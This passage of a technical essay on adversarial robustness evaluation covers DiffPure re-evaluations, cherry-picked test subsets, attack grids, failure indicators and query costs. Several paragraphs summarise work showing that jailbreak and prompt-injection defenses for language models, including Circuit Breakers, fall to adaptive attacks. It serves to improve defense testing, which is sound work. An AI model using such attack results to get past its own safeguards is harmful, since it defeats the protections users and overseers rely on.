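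DiffPure's robust accuracy under PGD was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84%, also on 512 images, with gradients from the shorter process. Its accuracy under AutoAttack, the standard ensemble of attacks, was 63.60%, which would still have overstated its robustness by about 17 points. The adversarially trained network that DiffPure had beaten scored 66.01% under PGD in these tests, 19 points ahead of DiffPure instead of 5 behind.

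Other defenses that process the image or its features at test time did even worse. GDMP, another diffusion method, fell from 75.59% to 24.06% accuracy, and DISCO, which uses a different kind of image model, fell from 47.18% to 0%. The Stable Neural ODE defense appeared to raise its underlying classifier's accuracy from 53.69% to 57.76% when the attack used adjoint gradients. With full gradients, accuracy was 49.28%, so the defense had made the classifier less robust.

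In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) attacked DiffPure again, this time with gradients through the whole process, and measured a robust accuracy of 45.83%. Doubling the number of noise draws gave 45.64%, and doubling the steps gave 46.16%. They contrast their result with the 51.13% that Lee and Kim reported for a larger classifier. But two separate samples of 512 images could easily differ by 6 points, so the choice of images alone might explain this last reduction of 5.3 points, though not the earlier drop of more than 20 points.

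Accuracy could still fall, even though the results were stable after doubling. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, then fixed the random noise so that the attack worked on exactly the version of the defense that would classify the image. Accuracy fell to 23.7% on CIFAR-10 and, at 4/255, to 29.5% on ImageNet. They also cite another group's figure of 16.8% for a similar fixed-noise test.

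| Evaluation of DiffPure (CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, AutoAttack with adjoint gradients | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, AutoAttack with the shorter process | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim, PGD with the shorter process | 46.84% |
| Li and colleagues, PGD with full gradients | 45.83% |
| Liu and Wei, PGD with fixed noise | 23.7% |

The last row measures something different from the others, because the attacker knows the noise in advance. Liu and Wei regard the fixed-noise figure as the defense's true robustness and attribute the other figures to misleading gradients. They found that perturbations made for one draw of the noise had little in common with those made for another, and that averaging over draws only partly closed the gap. Their argument persuasively explains why DiffPure is hard to attack. But if a deployed system draws fresh, secret noise for every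 image, an attacker can't aim at one known draw, and the fixed-noise figure may be too pessimistic. Accuracy against such an attacker is at most about 46%, subject to sampling error, and nobody has shown how much lower it is.

Even with all 10,000 test images, the original evaluation would have had a margin of ±0.9 points around a figure that was about 25 points too high. The standard deviations in these papers don't reflect this overestimate either. Lee and Kim report a standard deviation of 1.44 points over five runs, which leaves out the standard error of 2.2 points from the choice of images and any error from a weak attack.

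### Choosing the subset

All these margins apply to images drawn once, at random, before the researcher sees any results. Suppose someone draws 20 subsets of 512 images, measures a model whose accuracy is 70% on each, and reports the best result. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. One standard deviation is 2 points here, so reporting the best subset adds nearly 4 points on average. The best of five subsets would add about 2.4 points, and the best of 100 about 5.

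Reporting a confidence interval would not correct for choosing the most favorable subset. About 40% of the time, the usual 95% interval around the best of 20 subsets would lie entirely above the true value. Comparisons between models are distorted less when the models share a subset. If two models disagree on 6% of images, as A and B do above, picking the most favorable of 20 subsets adds about 2 points to the gap between them.

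This can happen without any plan to cheat. A researcher may draw a new subset after fixing a bug, drop images on which the attack crashed, or add images until the result looks good. Simmons and colleagues simulated this last habit. A simple safeguard is to pick the images by a public rule, such as the first 1,000 in the test set, and to publish the list.

Choosing the strongest of 20 attacks for each image differs from choosing the test images, because an attacker could also pick the strongest attack but gains nothing from which images the defender chose.

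### Getting more from 500 attacked images

Running a model on unaltered images takes little compute, and the results can make an estimate of robust accuracy from a small attacked sample more precise. Nie and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy on the whole test set, where DiffPure scored 89.02%. Multiplying that figure by the share of the subset's correctly classified images that remain correctly classified under attack would reduce the margin of error from about ±3.9 to ±3.3 points, with no further attacks.

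Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, go further by using the logit margin, the gap between a model's two highest raw output scores. They call a model margin-consistent if ranking images by this gap gives the same order as ranking them by their distance from the decision boundary. For such a model, a single cut-off in the logit margin separates the images that an attacker can change at a given ε from those that are safe. Their method has four steps:

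1. Pick about 500 test images at random and use an attack to find each one's distance.
2. Mark the images whose distance is no more than ε as vulnerable.
3. Find the cut-off in the logit margin that best reproduces the robust accuracy of these 500 images.
4. Run the model on all 10,000 images without an attack, and count those that it classifies correctly with a logit margin above the cut-off.

If the two rankings matched perfectly, the cut-off would fall between two neighboring images in the sample. Neighbors among 500 images are on average 0.2 percentage points apart in the full ranking, so the estimate would be very precise. In real models, the rankings match only approximately. Ngnawé and colleagues measured the match with Kendall's τ, the share of image pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. τ was between 0.68 and 0.82 for 17 of 19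 CIFAR-10 models, and 0.28 and 0.43 for the other two.

For most models, the average error against the AutoAttack score was below 2 points with samples of at least 300 images. Simply reporting the share of 300 random images that survive would already come close, with an average error of about 2.3 points at 50% accuracy. The estimates were inaccurate for the two models with a low τ.

Users of the method can first check the assumption by estimating τ from the attacked images. This estimate changed little with sample size in these experiments. For the two poor models, Ngnawé and colleagues raised τ to 0.57 and 0.62 by training a small network to predict a better score from each model's internal features. But this took 5,000 images with measured distances, far more than the 500 the method is supposed to need.

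A correction from survey statistics would make the method safer. Suppose a cut-off fixed in advance classifies 52% of the attacked images as robust, but 55% survive the attack. Adding the 3-point difference to the estimate for the full test set removes the bias on average, so even a poor ranking only widens the interval.

Any weakness in the attack that measured the distances also affects the estimate. The distances came from FAB, and on CIFAR-10 the robust accuracy calculated from them differed from AutoAttack's by an average of 1.3 points. If an attack overstates the distances of the 500 images, the cut-off will be too low, and the error will carry over to all 10,000.

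## Does fuller reporting remove cherry-picking or move it?

Someone who wants a defense to look strong can choose a favorable perturbation size, a weak attack, a flattering summary or an easy rival. Curves and grids remove some of these choices but leave others. The remaining choices do less harm when readers can notice them and correct for them. An attack that nobody ran is harder to notice than a horizontal axis that stops early, because the table has no blank entry for it.

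### What a curve and a minimum take away

A security curve removes the choice of a single ε, at least within the plotted range. An author can no longer rank either model A or model B first by choosing which ε to report, because the curves show where each model does better.

The attack frontier gives similar protection against weak attacks. As before, f(a(x)) is 1 if image x survives attack a and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a researcher starts with a pool of attacks P and adds more to make a larger pool Q. Then for every image x,

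minimum over a in Q of f(a(x)) ≤ minimum over a in P of f(a(x))

because Q contains every attack in P, and the smallest value in a set can't rise when the set grows. The inequality holds for each image, so it also holds for the average over images. Adding attacks can only lower robust accuracy or leave it unchanged, and a defender gains nothing by adding useless ones.

The lower figure is a better estimate only if each recorded success is real. This is easy to check for a deterministic image classifier. With a language model, the judge's false alarms also count as successes and can lower the figure, so a longer list of attacks may make a safe model look unsafe.

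The new attacks must also be run in addition to the original ones, without taking steps from them. Suppose an evaluator can run 1,000 steps per image and splits them evenly among ten attacks instead of giving them all to the strongest. The larger pool then contains only a 100-step version of the strongest attack, so it doesn't include the original pool, and robust accuracy may rise. Padding can therefore help a defender when the search budget is fixed.

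### Padding an average

Averages have no such protection. Suppose a paper tests a defense with ten attacks. Three strong attacks each leave 40% accuracy, and they break the same images. Seven weak attacks each leave 80%, and they break only images that the strong ones also break. The average is

(3 × 40% + 7 × 80%) / 10 = 68%

Ten more weak attacks of the same kind raise the average to 74%, while the per-example minimum stays at 40%.

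| Attacks in the pool | Average accuracy | Share of attacks that leave 80% | Per-example minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 strong, 7 weak | 68% | 70% | 40% |
| 3 strong, 17 weak | 74% | 85% | 40% |
| 3 strong, 97 weak | 78.8% | 97% | 40% |

With the last pool, the author could truthfully write that the defense keeps 80% accuracy against 97 of 100 attacks.

Weak attacks can easily make a grid look more thorough than it is. If a grid has runs of 100 and 1,000 iterations, adding runs of 1, 5 and 10 makes it two and a half times as large, but nearly all the new attacks will be weak. The short runs in the PAIR jailbreak grid on Mistral-7B had this effect.

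Statisticians have a similar worry about multiverse analysis, which assumes that the options at each decision are equally reasonable. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, object that researchers have little guidance on how to judge this, and ask what follows if some options are in fact better than others. They distinguish three kinds of decision:

- In a Type E decision, there are principled reasons to treat the options as equivalent.
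- In a Type N decision, there are principled reasons to treat them as not equivalent.
- In a Type U decision, the researcher can't tell. Del Giudice and Gangestad want any multiverse built on such decisions to be openly exploratory.

A few unsound options can dominate a multiverse because every option is combined with every other decision's options. If five decisions each have one sound and one unsound option, they combine into 32 specifications, only one of which is sound throughout. Counting how many of the 32 support a finding would mostly measure the effect of the unsound options. Linde and colleagues report that critics use the phrases "flooding the zone" and "manufacturing of doubt" for multiverses in which the choices behind each result are played down.

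Many attack settings are Type U before the test, because nobody knows which loss will work best against a new defense. Running the test shows which one does. Under a per-example minimum, poorly chosen settings waste computing time but don't distort the figure.

A faulty attack can still distort an attack grid's results. If a bug lets one attack exceed the allowed ε, every image it breaks will count against the defense. The grid's reliability therefore depends more on whether someone has checked each success than on whether each configuration was a sensible choice.

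### Choices that stay in view

An author who draws a full curve still chooses where it ends. Stopping the axis at 10/255 instead of 20/255 reverses the ranking of models A and B by area under the curve. But readers can see where the axis ends and ask why it stops before accuracy reaches zero.

Each curve covers only one norm, so a defender who reports a full curve still chooses the norm. Defenders may make this choice if they state it. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a paper claims robustness only to ℓ2 perturbations up to 1.5, an attack under ℓ∞ may be useful research but does not break the defense. The choice becomes misleading when the paper's conclusions omit the norm and call the model robust in general. Scionis and colleagues ranked one CIFAR-10 model first under ℓ∞ but sixteenth under ℓ2, and a complete ℓ∞ curve would not show the lower ranking.

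Authors who report a full curve no longer choose a single ε to summarize robustness, but they still choose a formula. The mean distance, the median and the largest ε with an acceptable failure rate can each rank a different model first. Readers can calculate all three from every image's distance or estimate them from the plot, but they can't do either if they have only the author's index.

Comparisons with other models are harder to check because the author chooses the rivals and how hard to attack them. Adding attacks can never raise a model's worst-case accuracy, so attacking rivals harder can make the new model look better. Suppose the rival is an exact copy of the new model. In the ten-image example, the new model keeps 50% accuracy under the original attack, and the copy keeps 40% when attacked with all three configurations. Both figures are valid upper bounds on robust accuracy, but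 the identical models appear to differ by 10 points.

Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing each defense's per-example result over all the attacks, under the same threat model. They also ask authors to use the strongest known result for older defenses. If later work has cut a defense's accuracy from 99% to 80%, authors should compare with 80%. They see no use in saying that one defense does better against attack X and another against attack Y, though such comparisons are easy to find in a large grid. If X is much weaker than Y, only the result for Y matters.

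### When a whole grid is wrong

The most serious problem is an attack that should be in the pool but isn't. A large grid can make it harder to notice, because many failed attacks look like a lot of evidence. If 500 attacks each had an independent 1% chance of breaking a vulnerable image, the chance that all of them would fail would be about 0.7%. But if all 500 follow the same gradient, and that gradient is zero, they will all fail, and the 500 results will contain little more information than one.

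*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from defensive distillation, a training method that makes the gradients of the usual loss numerically useless. The model kept 95% accuracy under the original attack, 99% under APGD with the cross-entropy loss, and 0% under APGD with the DLR loss. An evaluator could have tried hundreds of step sizes and restarts with cross-entropy and found nearly the same accuracy each time, even though it was more than 90 points too high.

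Attacks can also share a programming mistake. Pintor and colleagues found that PGD in four widely used libraries returned the last image from the search, even if the attack had found an adversarial example earlier and then lost it. A table with PGD results from all four would have looked like four separate checks, even though they shared the same mistake.

A paper can avoid the problem through its definition of robust accuracy. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), for instance, describes it as accuracy under a fixed-step PGD attack. No attack can be missing under that definition, but readers cannot infer from the resulting figure what a different attacker could do.

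The field has a long record of such omissions. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how researchers evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, then found that seven of nine defenses at a leading 2018 conference relied on obscured gradients. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented 13 more defenses, all from leading conferences. The developers of those 13 had already tried to use adaptive attacks, so asking for an adaptive attack did not guarantee a good one. Some of the successful strategies worked on several defenses, but none would have worked on all of them. A grid of every attack that had succeeded on earlier defenses could therefore still have omitted the one that would have broken the next.

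Re-evaluations from 2025 and 2026 describe the same failure in newer areas:

- *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) finds that most defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection no longer face strong adaptive attacks in their evaluations. It calls this state of affairs strictly worse than research on adversarial examples was a decade earlier. Instead of running one grid on everything, its researchers picked the attack they thought most likely to work against each defense.
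- *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites a re-evaluation of Circuit Breakers, a defense that works on a language model's internal representations. The attack succeeded 100% of the time on both released models, after only three changes to the one used in the original evaluation.
- *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) concerns attacks that reconstruct a model's training data. It concludes that researchers had tested privacy defenses with fixed attacks and fixed settings, so that some of the apparent privacy came from attacks that failed to work properly.

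Scionis and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their benchmark. Its pool contains only gradient-based attacks, so defenses that obscure their gradients or have non-differentiable parts are "not faithfully evaluated". The pool could include other kinds of attack, because the frontier requires only a distance for each image. Until it does, a high score for such a defense may mean only that the attacks in the pool are poorly suited to it.

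Omission matters much less for some defenses than for others. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, adversarial training has held up under adaptive attack, although it scales poorly and gives little protection outside the threat model used in training. AutoAttack and the ensembles of Scionis and colleagues give nearly the same results on adversarially trained models under ℓ∞. Such agreement between two pools of mostly gradient-based attacks would be weak evidence for an unfamiliar defense, but it is more convincing for adversarial training because determined attackers have tried to break it for years and failed.

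### Alarms for a failing attack

If evaluators can't be sure they have the right attack, it helps to know when the ones they have are malfunctioning. Pintor and colleagues built six automatic checks to detect this, based on how the attack's search went as well as its final result.

| Indicator | What sets it off |
|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is exactly zero, or the software can't compute it |
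| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by at least 10% on average |
| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a different image that doesn't fool the model |
| Incomplete optimization | The last ten steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss |
| Transfer failure | The altered image fools a stand-in model but not the real defense |
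| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation size |

They tried the indicators on seven defenses, with 100 test images for each. They repeated the original attack, noted which indicators it set off, repaired the faults and attacked again. They also ran the two versions of APGD without any repairs.

| Defense | Original attack | Indicators set off by the original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | After repairs |
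|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimization, unconstrained failure | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimization | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | Incomplete optimization, unconstrained failure | 0% | 0% | 0% |
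| Detector from *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* | 77% | Incomplete optimization, transfer failure, unconstrained failure | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | Transfer failure | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | Incomplete optimization, unconstrained failure | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Every original attack triggered at least one indicator. No indicator was triggered in two evaluations that Pintor and colleagues considered sound, one of an undefended network with 0% robust accuracy and one of an adversarially trained network with 48%. The 48% looks right, because Scionis and colleagues later measured about 51% for an adversarially trained model from the same software library, and the difference is well within the sampling error for 100 images.

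The table also shows roughly how much a small but varied pool of attacks can achieve. For four of the seven defenses, the lower of the two APGD results is within two points of the result after repairs, so trying both losses would have exposed the problem. Neither loss would have been enough alone, since DLR did far better on defensive distillation and cross-entropy did far better on the two defenses that reject suspicious inputs. For the other three defenses, the lower APGD result is still too high by 12, 19 and 50 points, and evaluating them properly required an attack adapted to the defense.

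This was a fairly easy test of the indicators. Pintor and colleagues picked most of these defenses because earlier work had shown their evaluations to be wrong, so the results don't show how often the indicators would catch an unknown fault.

They also applied both versions of APGD to six newer defenses, five from RobustBench or leading conferences and one from its developers' own code. They checked ten images for each defense. The unconstrained attack failed on all ten for the defense that appeared strongest, at 90% accuracy, and on two to five for each of the others. Pintor and colleagues call all these evaluations unreliable.

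That may be too harsh on some of the six defenses. For the one trained with unlabeled data, APGD left 59% and 55% accuracy on 100 images, and the full AutoAttack ensemble left 59.53% on all 10,000. An unlimited attack that fails has certainly missed adversarial examples, but that doesn't show that the figure at 8/255 is far off.

When none of the indicators flags a problem, the result is even harder to interpret. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which finds known kinds of bug without showing that a program has none. An attack might have usable gradients, converge smoothly and still settle on a poor solution. The indicators also work only for attacks that follow gradients, and two of the six repairs require someone to design a new loss for the specific defense.

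### Grids built by someone else

If authors can't be trusted to choose the options, perhaps someone else should choose them. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had AI agents build new grids for ten studies from a leading management journal. For each study:

1. One agent reproduced the published result from the authors' data and code.
2. Another listed alternative choices at every step of the analysis.
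3. A third rated each option as valid, questionable or invalid, and named the significance test to use before any new results existed.
4. A fourth ran the resulting grid, and a fifth checked its code.

The agents listed 1,857 options and threw out 281 as invalid. This screening responds directly to the complaint about unjustified options. The ten grids had 1,755 specifications in total. The share that kept the published direction and statistical significance ranged from 0% for two papers to 78% for one outcome in another.

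Outsiders found things that the original authors had left out. In five of the ten papers, an explicit statement about robustness did not hold in the paper's own data. One paper said that grouping the observations differently would not change its results, but every headline specification lost significance when they were regrouped. The original authors had often not discussed the choices that mattered most. Gao and Xiao stress that none of this establishes bad intent.

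But the agents also missed some options, and Gao and Xiao note that a specification no agent proposed doesn't count toward the verdict. When they repeated the procedure with a model from another company, the two models reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. For one of the other papers, the second model never proposed a control for existing trends that the first had included in every specification. In the second model's grid, 46% of specifications supported the paper, compared with 10% in the first's. In every case they observed, leaving out an option made the finding look more robust, although an omission could also have the opposite effect.

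Using more agents doesn't necessarily fix this. In a pilot study, 150 agents analyzed the same stock-market data independently, and all fitted the same basic type of trend line. None used an approach that 58% of human teams had chosen in an earlier study with a similar design. The wording of the instructions may explain part of the gap. Still, 150 agents with the same habits provide little variety, as do 500 attacks that follow the same gradient.

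In the grid for one of the ten papers, 91 of the 192 specifications supported the published finding. But when the agents checked for an effect before the event that supposedly caused it, they found one in 90 of those 91. The support probably came from a flaw that the specifications shared, and only a separate diagnostic test exposed it. The indicators of attack failure are the equivalent diagnostic tests for attacks.

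Outsiders also have to make judgments that decide the outcome. For another paper, the first set of agents chose a test under which none of the 180 specifications was significant. The second model chose a different test, and 38% of its specifications supported the finding. Readers can't settle such disputes, because Gao and Xiao keep the papers' identities and grids confidential to protect the authors.

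A grid of attacks chosen by outsiders therefore does more to stop authors from picking favorable attacks than to catch weaknesses that nobody yet knows how to test for. RobustBench's organizers, for example, run the attacks themselves, but their fixed ensemble of attacks still overestimated the robustness of the Stable Neural ODE defense by at least 7 points.

Outsiders are still in a stronger position with attacks than with regressions. The defense's developers can check any successful attack on an image classifier, so even an outsider who badly wants the defense to fail is useful. Success against a language model is less certain, because a hostile evaluator could pick a judge that counts almost anything as a success.

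The main difficulty has been a shortage of outside researchers to re-evaluate defenses. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing a defense, only one re-evaluated earlier defenses. The researchers who tested the 2018 conference defenses spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. AI agents could reduce that work, since Gao and Xiao's agents reproduced the main results of all ten papers. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. That may no longer be true, because agents can now read a paper, run its code and propose alternatives, but an agent that proposes only familiar attacks would leave the same gap as a fixed grid.

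### A verdict on each choice

The answer differs from one choice to the next, and depends on whether a reader could detect a bad choice and undo it.

| Choice | Does fuller reporting remove it? | Can a reader detect or undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| ε within the plotted range | Yes | Nothing is left to undo |
| Weak attacks added as padding | Yes with a per-example minimum, no with an average | Yes, if the paper gives each attack's result for each image |
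| End of the axis | No, it replaces the choice of ε | Easy to see, but only new tests can extend the curve |
| Norm | No | Easy to see, but only new tests can fill the gap |
| Summary number | No, it moves to the choice of formula | Yes, if the distances are public |
| Rival models and how hard to attack them | No | Only if the paper gives the settings for every model |
| Test images | No | Partly, if the author picked them by a public rule |
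| Judge, for language models | No | Yes, if the replies are public |
| Attacks missing from the pool | No | Only by finding an attack that works |

There is a fairly strong case that fuller reporting removes cherry-picking for ordinary adversarially trained classifiers. Different pools of attacks give nearly the same accuracy on these models, so an author can cherry-pick mainly through the choice of ε, norm and summary. Reporting curves under several norms leaves little room to do this.

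For a new kind of defense, a missing attack matters more than everything else in the table. Picking the best of 20 random subsets of 512 images raises a model's reported accuracy by about 4 points, whereas attacking defensive distillation with the wrong loss raised its reported accuracy by more than 90. A paper could print full curves under four norms, with hundreds of attacks behind each, and still make an error that large. One serious attempt to break such a defense with an attack designed for it is better evidence than several hundred more settings of attacks designed for something else.

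## What should an evaluation report, and what does it cost?

Suppose a team has built a new CIFAR-10 defense, model D, and wants to publish results that outsiders can check. Before running any attack, it writes down a plan:

- **Threat model:** The attacker wants any wrong label and has the code and the weights. Carlini and colleagues let a defender keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. Fresh random noise for each image qualifies. A fixed vector added to every output does not, because subtraction reveals it.
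- **Images:** The first 1,000 in the test set.
- **Curves:** One each for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, running until accuracy reaches zero.
- **Grid:** The 12,000-query ensemble of Scionis and colleagues for each norm, and Square Attack on 50 random images as a check on the gradients.

After running the grid, the team asks someone to break model D with an attack designed for it. The results (invented here) might look like this:

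| Norm and size | Grid alone | Grid and adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, 12 | 14% | 12% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 63% | 60% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 58% | 51% |

Both columns use the per-example minimum. The first allows a fair comparison with other models that faced the same grid, and the second is the best estimate of model D's own robustness. The team also prints the full curves, each with a band of ±4.3 points for sampling error, and releases the distances behind them. A few rows for ℓ∞, in units of 1/255, could be:

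| Test image | FMN | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Adaptive attack | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 7.4 | 8.0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 13.0 | 11.8 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5.2 | No success | 5.9 | 5.5 | 5.2 |

At 8/255 the grid breaks images 1 and 4 but misses image 2, which only the adaptive attack breaks. The model mislabels image 3 without any attack. Each part of the report makes a different check possible later:

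| Part of the report | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Decide whether a new attack breaks the claim or falls outside it |
| Dated plan | Notice attacks, images or norms that disappeared after the results came in |
| Curve for each norm | Find the accuracy at another ε and see whether it reaches zero |
| Band | Judge whether a gap could come from the choice of images |
| Distance for each image and attack | Remove a faulty attack, add a new one, calculate another summary, or compare two models image by image |
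| Separate column for the adaptive attack | See how much the grid missed |
| Altered images, weights and code | Confirm each success and try further attacks |

The files are small. A dozen attack runs on 1,000 images under three norms give 36,000 distances, which take up less than a megabyte. Storing the most successful altered version of each image under each norm adds about 37 megabytes at full precision. Rounding to whole pixel values would save space, but it could undo a perturbation that barely crosses the decision boundary. Carlini and colleagues also ask researchers to release the exact model they evaluated, with a one-line script that runs the whole defense on an input.

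### What the queries cost

At 12,000 queries per image, 1,000 images take 12 million queries per norm, or 36 million for model D's three norms. The full CIFAR-10 test set would take 120 million per norm.

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* that AutoAttack took 114.6 hours on one V100 graphics card to evaluate the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench. It used about 7,240 passes per image, or 72 million for the test set, which is roughly 175 per second. At that speed, 12 million queries take 19 hours and 120 million take almost eight days. The ensembles would probably be slower, because backward passes usually take longer than forward ones and make up half of the ensembles' queries, compared with a fifth of AutoAttack's.

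The size of the network matters just as much. In *Less Is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025), AutoAttack used about 5,800 queries per image on both a small 18-layer network and a large transformer, but took 11 times as long on the transformer. Randomized defenses also take more computation to evaluate. If the attacker averages each gradient over 20 draws of the noise, a run of 1,000 queries grows to 20,000.

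Minimum-norm attacks take many queries to evaluate a single ε but relatively few to produce a whole curve. AutoAttack stops attacking an image once it succeeds, and the query counts that Scionis and colleagues report imply that it uses nearly 10,000 queries on each image that survives and only about 200 on most others. Model A's robust accuracy averages 41% over its curve, so ten AutoAttack runs at evenly spaced points on a similar curve would take about 41,000 queries per image, more than three times as many as the largest ensemble.

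### More images or more queries

A team with a budget of 12 million queries could attack 1,000 images with 12,000 queries each or 3,000 images with 4,000 each. At 50% robust accuracy, the second plan narrows the margin of error from ±3.1 to ±1.8 percentage points. But an attack with fewer queries per image misses more adversarial examples, which raises the measured accuracy.

One way to compare the plans is by their expected squared error. If the cheaper attack overstates accuracy by b, then for n images and a true robust accuracy of p,

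expected squared error = b² + p(1 − p)/n

At 50% accuracy, the second term is 2.5 squared percentage points for 1,000 images and 0.83 for 3,000. The longer attack is therefore better if the extra queries lower measured accuracy by more than about 1.3 points (b² > 1.67). This threshold is lower when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%, because sampling error is smaller. At 10% accuracy, for example, it is about 0.8 points.

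The table applies this rule to the 13 held-out models of Scionis and colleagues, using their robust accuracies at the standard perturbation sizes.

| Norm | Average fall from 4,000 to 12,000 queries | Largest fall | Models for which more queries are better |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1.5 points | 3.2 points | 11 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 points | 1.5 points | 5 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.1 points | 0.6 points | 0 of 13 |

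The team should attack more images under ℓ∞ and should usually attack each image for longer under ℓ1. Under ℓ2, all five ImageNet models need more queries, but none of the eight CIFAR-10 models do. The calculation assumes the 12,000-query result is correct. If that attack also misses adversarial examples, the case for more queries is somewhat stronger, because the errors are added together before they are squared.

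The team can measure which case applies. The smaller ensembles are contained in the larger ones, so it can attack 2,000 images with 4,000 queries each, then continue to 12,000 on a random 500 of them. This also takes 12 million queries. The team measures how far accuracy falls on the 500 images with the longer attack and subtracts that fall from the result for all 2,000. If the fall is 1.5 points and accuracy is near 50%, the corrected estimate has a margin of about ±2.4 points, compared with ±3.1 from 1,000 images, and avoids the error that the shorter attack would introduce.

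### Rejecting weak models early

A lab can sometimes reject a model using an attack with few queries, as in the earlier comparison of C9 with C6. It can stop after 4,000 queries per image if the candidate's curve is already below the reference's 12,000-query curve on the same images, because more queries could only lower the candidate's curve. At 8/255, Scionis and colleagues measured 36.0% accuracy for C9 and 66.7% for C6.

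Each rejection saves 8 million of the 12 million queries needed for 1,000 images. A lab that screens ten candidates and rejects six this way would use 72 million queries instead of 120 million. The same reasoning applies to the area under the curve, which also can only fall.

A new attack on C6 would have to remove more than 30 points to reverse the order at 8/255. If the gap were one or two points, a stronger attack on the reference or a different sample of images could easily reverse the order.

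A network that does well against a short attack may still do badly against a longer one. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, attacked 42 general-purpose pretrained image networks with 10 steps of PGD and then with 200. One network kept 60.1% of its correct answers after 10 steps but only 8.4% after 200, while another lost only 2.0 points. Accuracy after 10 steps was almost uncorrelated with the size of the later fall (rank correlation −0.006). Running the longer attack on every network took 41.03 GPU-hours, compared with 2.15 for the shorter one.

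They found a better warning sign in data from the cheap attack. The margin is the gap between the correct label's score and that of its closest rival on the unaltered image. For each image they calculate

drift = (fall in margin after ten steps − fall after one step) / fall that the gradient predicts for one step

If the gradient predicts a fall of 2, one step achieves 1.5 and ten steps achieve 3.5, the drift is 1. A high drift means the attack gained a lot by changing direction after the first step, so it may gain more if it continues. The median drift had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the later loss of accuracy.

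Seventeen of the 42 networks lost at least 20 points. If a lab could run the long attack on only 11 networks, choosing those with the highest drift would have found 11 of the 17. Choosing by accuracy after 10 steps would have found five, about as many as a random choice. These networks were not published defenses, so drift may be less useful for adversarially trained models, whose ℓ∞ accuracy changes little with more queries.

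### Cheaper attacks and what they miss

Melis and colleagues measured the effect of leaving out parts of AutoAttack. On three adversarially trained models, its two APGD attacks alone came within 0.2 points of the full ensemble and needed about 1,300 to 1,700 queries per image instead of 5,700 to 8,100. A fourth model, which obscures its gradients, kept 24.4% accuracy under the two APGD attacks and 13.5% under all four, with Square Attack accounting for the whole difference.

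A small test can help an evaluator who doesn't know which kind of model they have. Square Attack broke an additional 10.9% of the images on the fourth model, so on 50 random images it would have had about a 99.7% chance (1 − 0.891^50) of breaking at least one that the other attacks missed. Model D's plan therefore includes Square Attack on 50 images. If it breaks any that the gradient attacks missed, the team should run it on all 1,000 and find out what is wrong with the gradients.

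The constraint relaxation attack of Pan and colleagues saves more by changing how the search works. It runs in cycles of 30 steps and halves its step size at the start of each. For the first ten steps of a cycle, the perturbation may exceed ε by one step size, which helps the search avoid getting stuck. The limit then returns to ε, and a perturbation counts as a success only if it fits within that limit.

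On 95 of 105 RobustBench models under ℓ∞, this attack left lower accuracy than AutoAttack, with on average 38 times fewer forward passes and 16 times fewer backward passes. On the 50 models with published individual results, it never left accuracy more than 0.06 points higher than AutoAttack did. For the top CIFAR-10 model, it lowered the measured robust accuracy from 73.71% to 73.59% with 173 passes per image. Attacking the whole CIFAR-10 test set at that rate takes 1.7 million passes, a seventh of the number needed to attack 1,000 images with the largest ensemble.

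However, that gives only one point on one curve. The attack also relies on gradients, and RobustBench excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, so these results don't show how well it works on those models. It is a good replacement for AutoAttack on ordinary adversarially trained models under ℓ∞, but evaluating an unfamiliar defense still requires an attack that works without gradients.

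An evaluation can also shorten the attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40 and tests only 2,500 of the 10,000 images. Its robust accuracy is half a point above the leaderboard's, which the paper attributes to borderline images that survive the shorter attack. The choice of images could also explain the difference, since accuracy on a random sample of that size can easily differ from accuracy on the full set by a point.

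### Fixing the grid in advance

Readers can't notice that a report omits a successful attack unless they know which attacks the team planned to run. A dated plan lists those attacks, and readers can also use it to check whether the team changed the images or the summary after seeing the results.

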